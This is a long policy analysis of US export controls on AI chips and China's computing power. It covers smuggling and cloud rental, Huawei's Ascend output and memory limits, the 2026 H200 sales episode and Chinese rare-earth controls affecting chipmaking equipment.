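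Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Horinger site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Colossus 2 would therefore hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

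Epoch estimates Horinger's computing power without a direct count of its chips. Its analysts check satellite images for finished buildings with running cooling fans and estimate from the cooling equipment how much electricity each building can use. They combine this with company disclosures and what they know of the supply and efficiency of Huawei's Ascend chips. They estimate that Horinger's computing power grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and they expect it to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

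Chips seem to be scarcer in China than places to put them. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. China thus has more than two-fifths as much data-centre capacity as the United States but, on Epoch's customs-based figures, only about a seventh as much AI computing power. The contrast is only suggestive, because many of China's data centres do ordinary computing and could not house AI chips without expensive changes.

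### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk tried to count everything Chinese companies could use, whoever owned it and however it reached them.

| Source of computing power | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
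| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch estimates for the whole world. In a second analysis, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author admits that this second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so the match gives only limited support to the figure.

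China's industry ministry reported that the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, that equals about 2.2 million H100s. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rented ones, at roughly the end of 2025.

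Estimates of smuggling have grown. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The middle estimate would have been about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes smugglers carried more of the newest chips.

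Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggling supplied about a third of the computing power inside China. The controls therefore fail to stop a lot of smuggling, but they still make things harder for buyers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026. Owners of smuggled chips also cannot get help from Nvidia when a large cluster breaks down.

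Rented computing power is the hardest part to measure. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and apparently do not tell the US government either, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would give a figure.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects China to rely much more on rented chips. In October 2026, it forecast that China's usable computing power would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Rented chips would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, nearly a third of the total. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that IFP attributes 24 percent of China's current computing power to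 renting and 22 percent to smuggling. The forecast assumes that earlier trends continue, so the November rule on rented computing power may make it inaccurate.

Chinese companies can probably train large models on chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk doubts this, arguing that data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign site. But during training, the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same building, and the customer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. People in the data-centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing, in an article republished by 华尔街见闻 as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, that many Chinese companies do this, training models abroad and running the finished ones at home.

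### China's share without the controls

China's small share of the world's chips is not all due to export controls, since its companies also spend less. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could spend about $104 billion on capital projects this year, more than double last year's figure, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan as much as $740 billion. If every dollar bought the same amount of computing power, the three Chinese companies would get

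$$\frac{104}{104 + 740} \approx 12 \text{ percent}$$

of what the seven companies buy together.

That 12 percent is more than twice the 5 percent that Epoch found Chinese companies owned, so the controls may have denied them over half of the computing power they would otherwise have owned. But it is slightly less than the 14 percent of world computing power that ChinaTalk thinks China could use. By this rough estimate, renting and smuggling had replaced all the computing power that the controls withheld by the end of 2025, though at higher prices and with a constant risk of losing access.

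The calculation probably understates what China would buy without controls. Companies that cannot get the chips they want have less reason to build data centres for them, so the controls cause some of the low spending. The calculation also leaves out buyers other than the seven companies, on both sides. But Chinese AI companies have less income to spend. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. More chips would raise their revenue only if customers were willing to pay.

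Opponents of chip sales point to how much computing power Nvidia could supply to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s sold to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce on its own until 2028 or 2029. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so those chips would also exceed ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. IFP made a similar case against selling advanced chips, noting that Huawei planned nothing to match the H200 until late 2027. These figures describe what American companies might sell if both governments allowed it. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025, so part of the shortage since then has been China's own choice.

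The controls could deny China much more computing power in the next few years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad. If Washington enforced its limits on smuggling and rented chips and stopped licensing H200s, the American lead in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

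| American lead in 2030, according to Rhodium | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Washington trades access for concessions | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Washington enforces strictly | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would more than triple the American lead in computing power if Chinese chip production stayed weak, but would increase it by only about two-thirds if production grew quickly. How much computing power the controls deny China therefore depends increasingly on whether Chinese factories can replace the chips the controls block.

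### Why the models are only months apart

The best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, according to the IFP research that ServerNews describes, although the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. Researchers usually measure such a lag by counting the months between an American model first reaching a benchmark score and a Chinese model matching it. The result depends on the benchmarks and doesn't reflect stronger models that companies have not released or how many customers each side can serve.

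A 16-fold advantage should be worth more than six months. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If a model's quality depended only on this, China would be behind by

$$\frac{\ln 16}{\ln 4.1} \approx 2.0 \text{ years.}$$

Chinese developers have made up nearly a year and a half, perhaps partly because the 16-fold figure covers whole countries. American companies divide their chips among many competing models and experiments, while a Chinese developer can put most of its chips into one model.

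Efficiency is the explanation Chinese developers prefer. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on China, says that China's AI industry focuses on making models efficient, partly because chips and capital are scarce and partly because Beijing wants it to. DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example. But efficiency can close the gap only while Chinese companies alone use the methods. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American company can adopt them and get the same improvement on many more chips.

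Chinese companies also had time to buy good chips. Between the first controls in October 2022 and the revision a year later, they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, by ChinaTalk's count. Nvidia had slowed only the links between these chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that developers had used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models it studied, which were released from 2017 to 2024. The short lag in those years is therefore poor evidence that China could manage without American chips.

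Another possible explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets a developer benefit from work that took someone else far more computing power. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale. He also said Moonshot had trained its own model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. According to 华尔街见闻, that model, Kimi K3, came close to the leading American models in several evaluations and beat some of them. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from self-reliance and openness, and objected to Washington politicizing technology.

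IFP considers distillation a key reason for the short lag, but neither IFP's assessment nor Kratsios's accusation includes an estimate of how many months it saves. If it saves many, the lag mostly reflects how quickly Chinese developers can follow American ones, and they might fall much further behind if they had to work alone. Conversely, if American companies blocked distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind, supporters of the chip controls might wrongly credit the controls.

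A lag of six months does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese developers with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips might have caught up completely. But supporters of the controls can explain any short lag by pointing to old stockpiles, smuggling or distillation, and then no result would count against the policy. Enforcing the November rule would be a fairer test, because it would cut off rented chips as older chips wear out. If the lag still stayed at six months through 2027, it would be hard to argue that a lack of computing power holds Chinese developers back.

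### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have mostly said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In the technical report for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said the model had less general knowledge than the leading American ones because the company had used less computing power to train it.

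eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) described Chinese technology leaders as tempering expectations that China would soon pull ahead. Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that month that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He complained that serving existing customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, leaving little for research. A benchmark lag would not directly show this shortage, but a company that can run fewer experiments should make fewer discoveries over time.

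The most specific recent statements are about rented chips. According to 정, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing power abroad, because Chinese chips cannot make up for the loss. Zhipu, another leading developer, has had trouble with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026.

In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible, along with Liang's claims about Huawei's hardware in a leaked transcript.

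Huawei sells these chips, so it has a commercial reason to sound optimistic. Model developers have mixed motives. Complaining about a shortage might persuade Beijing to allow more imports from Nvidia, but it also discourages investors and customers. DeepSeek's admission about V3.2 is the most credible of these statements, since the company was explaining a specific weakness in a product it was trying to promote.

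### Military use

The stated purpose of the controls is to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces, which used American chips before the controls began. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them American designs.

Chinese institutions with military ties have kept buying chips despite the controls. From July 2025 to January 2026, universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats using public records. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the chips also power the surveillance of religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents.

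The studies that counted 97 and 56 chips cover different institutions over different lengths of time, so comparing their totals cannot show whether the controls have reduced military use. Both include only purchases that left a public record, and military buyers have had more reason to hide what they buy since the controls began. Showing a reduction would take a consistent count of the computing power available to the armed forces before and after 2022, including rented chips and whatever they use through civilian companies.

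A few dozen chips are enough to run a large open-weight model or to train software that recognises vehicles in drone footage. If smugglers can bring hundreds of thousands of chips into China, no realistic level of enforcement will stop a few dozen from reaching a military laboratory.

The controls are more likely to limit military work that needs thousands of chips, such as training a frontier model or running large numbers of AI agents in cyber-operations. But China's armed forces could use models that Moonshot or DeepSeek had already trained, so they might be no further behind the United States than the country's commercial developers are. If chips remain scarce, Beijing can also supply the military first, leaving civilian companies to bear most of the shortage.

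## Whether the controls made China replace American chips

By late 2026 Huawei was probably selling more AI chips in China than Nvidia was, yet Chinese AI companies still could not buy enough of them. Whether China has replaced American chips therefore depends on the measure. By market share, it has replaced them once most of the chips its companies buy are Chinese. Measuring by quantity is stricter, because Chinese factories must supply as much computing power as those companies would otherwise have bought from the United States.

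People who think the export controls backfired usually cite Chinese chips' share of the Chinese market, while people who think the controls work usually cite the number of chips. Suppose Chinese companies used to buy 100 American chips a year, the controls cut that to 10, and Chinese factories start making 10 equally good ones. Chinese chips now have half the market, but they have replaced only 10 of the 90 lost American chips, or 11 percent. If Washington then blocked the last 10, the Chinese share would rise to 100 percent without Chinese factories making any more chips.

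### Huawei's share of a small market

Huawei earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and is expected to earn about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have about 50 percent in 2026 and Nvidia 8 percent.

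If Bernstein's market shares refer to revenue, Huawei's sales imply a total market of about $19 billion in 2025 and $24 billion in 2026. That is small compared with the capital spending of the big American technology companies, but weak demand does not explain this. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June that Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

### What limits Huawei's output

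Huawei's first difficulty is the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, which largely determines how many transistors fit on a square millimetre of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process, which doesn't use extreme ultraviolet machines, fits 113 million. The TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits about 224 million. Huawei therefore needs roughly twice as much silicon for the same circuitry, and Epoch expects that ratio to last until 2030 because TSMC keeps improving too.

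Using more silicon lowers the yield, which is the share of dies that work. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the yield is approximately

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, an AI die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of just 12 percent.

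This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch says Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. The Ascend 950 of 2026 depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in Epoch's example, about 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with about 35 percent of the smaller ones.

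The tightest limit now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, are only beginning to mass-produce HBM.

Huawei responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, which probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, is meant for the stage when a model reads a user's request. This takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has HBM and suits the stage when the model writes its answer, which depends more on memory speed.

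Epoch's middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, the same number Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents breaks down roughly as follows:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
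| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Epoch's estimate implies that about two-fifths of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026 depends on foreign memory that the controls are supposed to block. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, because Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory. Epoch calls the result highly speculative.

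Huawei can partly compensate for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei already sells a system that joins 384 and plans to ship one that joins 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared and possibly congested switches, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works. Even if it works well, it would help customers get more out of each Ascend chip without increasing the number Huawei can sell.

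### Epoch AI's projection to 2031

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. It would be about 6 percent at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

| Year | Assumption about memory | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
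|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | all sources | 880,000 | under 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | about 11 million | about 11% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2030 | very fast growth of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Epoch calculates the 2028 figures by multiplying two gaps. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, because CXMT will expand from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000. But it also expects the gap per gigabyte to grow to about 9 times as Nvidia's chips improve, so the combined gap would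 still be about 100 times.

After that, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuitry to fit more transistors in each square millimetre of chip area. It is testing this on phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028. Epoch concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 but leaves open whether it might later.

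The 1 percent figure leaves out smuggled memory and also chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's units this year, so the fall from 4 percent is not a forecast that Huawei will decline. Huawei's published plans contain no further chips like the 950PR, but it could add some if HBM stayed scarce.

Nvidia's worldwide output is also the wrong yardstick for substitution, since Huawei does not have to supply Microsoft. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent account for about 12 percent of the capital spending planned by the seven large American and Chinese companies compared earlier. If China would buy the same share of Nvidia's chips in an open market, it would take

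$$0.12 \times 23 \text{ million} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei makes less than a third of that. Epoch assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power Chinese designers produce, so all Chinese designers together would replace about 40 percent.

The same calculation makes Epoch's outlook for 2030 look better for China than Epoch's own comparison does. Twelve percent of Nvidia's 2028 output would be about 12 million H100-equivalents, which Huawei would reach in 2030 in the optimistic case. China would then have replaced American chips in quantity as well, but only relative to what it would have bought two years earlier.

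### Whether the controls created Huawei's market

Huang has argued for years that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. In April 2026, he said that conceding that market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his view that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, where it can improve its products without having to beat Nvidia's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, believes the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

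The main objection to Huang's account is that China wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022. In 2014, the State Council issued a national plan for the chip industry, and the government set up an investment fund of about 139 billion yuan. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. CXMT was founded in 2016. Huawei must have begun designing its first Ascend chips well before it announced them in October 2018, and the United States didn't put the company on the Entity List until seven months after the announcement.

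These plans show what Beijing wanted, but Chinese companies were not following them. In 2021 factories in China, many of them foreign-owned, made only about a sixth of the chips the country used, and by Huang's account Nvidia still had nearly all of the market for AI chips. A developer that could buy an A100 had little reason to use an Ascend, which had less mature software. Huang's argument is strong on this point, because the controls gave private companies a reason to do what the government had been asking for. Relying on a supplier that Washington might cut off at any time had become a business risk.

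The case that the controls made China replace American chips is weaker on supply. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend chips, and without the American rule of 2020, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC and used foreign memory. Without any controls, Huawei would have had fewer captive customers but far more chips, and probably better ones. The controls on finished chips sent customers to Huawei, while the controls on chipmaking machines, memory and TSMC's services limited what it could sell them. Together, one would expect these controls to raise Huawei's share and hold down China's total supply, and both have happened.

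Washington can also control chips and chipmaking equipment separately. Selling H200s while withholding lithography machines would, in theory, take customers from Huawei without helping SMIC. The case against this is that Chinese developers would get the computing power immediately, while any harm to Huawei would take years and would depend on Beijing letting the chips in.

There is more statistical evidence about American companies than about Chinese ones. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors compared American suppliers before and after the United States put export controls on their Chinese customers. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. They lost about $130 billion in combined market value, and their profits, employment and bank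 loans fell. The study found no evidence that the lost trade moved to the United States or to friendly countries. This fits the view that controls leave more business open to Chinese suppliers than the rules require, but the study does not measure how much of that business they won.

A similar comparison of Chinese companies would be harder to interpret. BIS tends to list the most advanced ones, which might have grown faster than others anyway, and Beijing may support a company more generously after it is listed. Since October 2022 the chip rules have also applied to the whole country, so there are no unaffected Chinese AI companies to compare with.

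### What happened when Washington reopened sales

The January 2026 change to licensing for Nvidia's H200 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. If American controls were all that kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, sales should have recovered within months.

The controls did not make China replace American chips. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026) reported the next day, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that more buyers had American licences but few chips had arrived. By the time Washington allowed the sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips and was holding back imports.

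Beijing relaxed this a little in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first substantial deliveries under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) adds that these were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200s draw 70 megawatts before cooling.

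Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is at most 80,000 chips, which would provide less than a tenth of the computing power Huawei is adding this year. But the sales equal four-fifths of the roughly $3 billion that Huawei's AI chips bring in per quarter. They are also more than 8 percent of a $24 billion market, so Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia's share, made before the August deliveries, was probably too low.

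These ten months are good evidence that Chinese companies still wanted American chips. They bought billions of dollars' worth of a two-year-old design as soon as both governments let them, despite the American tariff and the licence conditions. Smuggling is further evidence of this demand. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips". Huawei's large share is therefore due more to limited access to American chips than to a preference for Huawei's.

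The delay until August also shows that lifting an American control does not undo its effects, because Beijing can keep the market closed. Beijing's reasons for doing so are unclear from this episode. According to Huang, three years of controls convinced Chinese leaders that they could never rely on Nvidia again. The rival explanation is that they had always wanted to protect Huawei, and American controls had made it unnecessary for them to restrict imports themselves. Either explanation fits Beijing's behaviour in 2026. Beijing let Nvidia sell freely before October 2022, which supports Huang's explanation, but Huawei had much less to offer then, so protecting it would have hurt Chinese developers more.

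Chinese demand for the H200 is also a poor guide to what companies would buy under free trade. Buyers knew that either government could change its policy, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were not on offer. A Chinese company that preferred Ascend chips under these conditions might have chosen differently with a secure supply of the best American chips.

### Nvidia's halt and Huang's return

The sales ended after one substantial quarter. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November, the day after BIS issued its remote-access rule. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

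Political pressure is one likely explanation. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, and that its chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Weaker demand is another. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that some Chinese customers cancelled or delayed orders after Huang left. They may have doubted that Nvidia would keep supplying them without him.

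The sales did not restart after Huang returned on 23 November. That day the United States added Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary to its trade blacklist. Alibaba called the allegations of diversion "erroneous", and Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. By early December Nvidia had announced no new shipments, although the January licensing policy was still in force.

Huang still defends licensed sales, but more cautiously than before. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate committee that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first. The statement does not mention the H200, and it leaves policy on China to the government. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim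 Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit. The committee has asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, to testify on 17 December and has authorized a subpoena if he refuses.

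## What the rare-earth controls have damaged and how fast supply can be replaced

China's rare-earth licensing rules stopped car production within weeks in 2025, but by early December 2026 no chip factory was known to have stopped for lack of these metals. An AI chip contains almost none of them. AI is exposed mainly through the machines that make chips, and the shortages affecting those machines grew worse during 2026. Refineries outside China already produce some dysprosium and terbium, but they will produce very little yttrium, which chipmaking machines need, before 2028.

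### Where the minerals enter AI hardware

Chip factories carve circuits into wafers using etchers, which are chambers filled with a corrosive, electrically charged gas. The gas also corrodes the chamber walls, and a particle that flakes off can ruin a chip, so toolmakers line etchers with yttrium oxide or yttrium fluoride, as Geopolitechs explains. These linings wear out, so factories keep needing yttrium after they buy the machines. Lithography machines, and the implanters that shoot charged atoms into silicon, contain magnets with dysprosium. Other tools use samarium-cobalt magnets. Chipmakers can replace several of these elements only at extra cost and with changes to their production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten global chipmaking supply chains*.

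Data centres themselves also contain rare earths. *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction* lists neodymium magnets in cooling fans and hard disks, and erbium in the amplifiers that boost signals in fibre-optic cables. Several other minerals that China controls matter at least as much.

| Material | Use in AI hardware | Chinese control in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | linings of etchers | licence |
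| Dysprosium, terbium, samarium | magnets in chipmaking machines | licence |
| Neodymium | magnets in hard disks and fans | none, unless the magnet contains dysprosium or terbium |
| Erbium | fibre-optic amplifiers | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Germanium | lenses for industrial lasers | licence |
| Gallium | chips that convert power | licence |
| Indium | lasers that carry data between servers | licence |
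| Tungsten | metal contacts inside chips | licence |

Data centres need only a small quantity of magnets for their hard disks. A large disk holds perhaps 15 grams of magnet, and data centres buy roughly 60 million a year. That makes 900 tonnes, less than 2 percent of the about 58,000 tonnes of magnets that China exported in 2024. Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* uses a deliberately aggressive scenario in which the world's data-centre capacity doubles by 2030. Even if disk purchases also doubled, disks would remain a minor use of magnets. Most of these magnets probably need no Chinese licence, since a hard disk runs much cooler than a car motor and needs little or no dysprosium.

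Indium is a more direct risk to AI. The lasers that link servers in an AI cluster are built on indium phosphide wafers, and China has required licences to export that material since February 2025. AXT, an American company that makes the wafers in Beijing, waited months for its first licences.

Germanium has become a bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. Carbon dioxide lasers cut wafers, drill holes in the boards that chips sit on and help generate the light in ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The lenses in these lasers contain germanium, and many come from Japan. A Korean maker of laser equipment told the Korean newspaper ETNews that its Japanese lens supplier had about a year's stock of germanium at the start of 2026 and almost none by December. Customers used to wait at most a year for these lenses and now reportedly wait three or four years.

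### How long stocks last

A senior TSMC executive said the company has enough rare earths for one to two years, according to Wccftech's *TSMC claim rare earths supply chain is steady in the shorter term*. *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) reports that chipmakers in the United States and Britain said they could still get what they needed, but with more paperwork and at higher prices. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia reported no effect on its production in November.

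These statements are less reassuring than they sound, because a shortage reaches chip factories last. The powder maker, coating company and toolmaker between the refinery and the factory each hold their own stocks. Lens makers' germanium stocks, for example, fell from a year's supply to nearly nothing while chip production continued normally. If the yttrium shortage lasts, it will probably delay deliveries of new machines and make spare parts more expensive before it reduces chip production. Late deliveries would slow construction of new chip factories, including the ones AI companies are counting on.

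### Car factories and arms makers

An electric car contains one or two kilograms of rare-earth magnets, about as much as a hundred hard disks. Ordinary cars have them too, in power steering, seat motors and sensors. Chinese magnet exports fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May 2025, roughly a quarter of the level a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. European automotive suppliers also reported idle production lines.

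The stoppages ended after the June deal, which reportedly also covered Nvidia's H20. China's leverage over American AI policy therefore worked through companies that have little to do with AI. The White House had to respond to closed car plants in 2025, though it could have ignored a possible shortage of etcher linings in 2027.

China still refuses to supply arms makers at all, despite the trade truce. They need little material. An F-35 fighter contains about 23 kilograms of samarium magnets, so the 190 or so jets Lockheed Martin delivers in a year take less than five tonnes. The Pentagon can afford almost any price for that amount, but it has to find a magnet maker outside China. Camba says the American defence stockpile could supply selected manufacturers for several months. A procurement rule already forbids Chinese-made magnets in American weapons, and on 1 January 2027 it is due to extend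 to magnets containing metals mined or refined in China. Arms makers would need new suppliers by then even if Beijing lifted its controls.

Military and civilian jet engines depend on yttrium, which keeps the heat-resistant coating on their turbine blades from cracking. According to FDD, China shipped 333 tons of yttrium to the United States in the eight months before it began requiring export licences in April 2025, and 17 tons in the eight months after. FDD also says aerospace companies have been rationing the metal.

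### Shortages during the truce

China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026), though Beijing limited sales to the United States and Japan. China shipped 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States in August, 13 percent less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). China's exports of all rare earths fell by only 8.7 percent by weight in the first ten months of the year (ПРАЙМ, *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%*, 2026). Cheap, uncontrolled elements such as lanthanum and cerium make up most of that weight.

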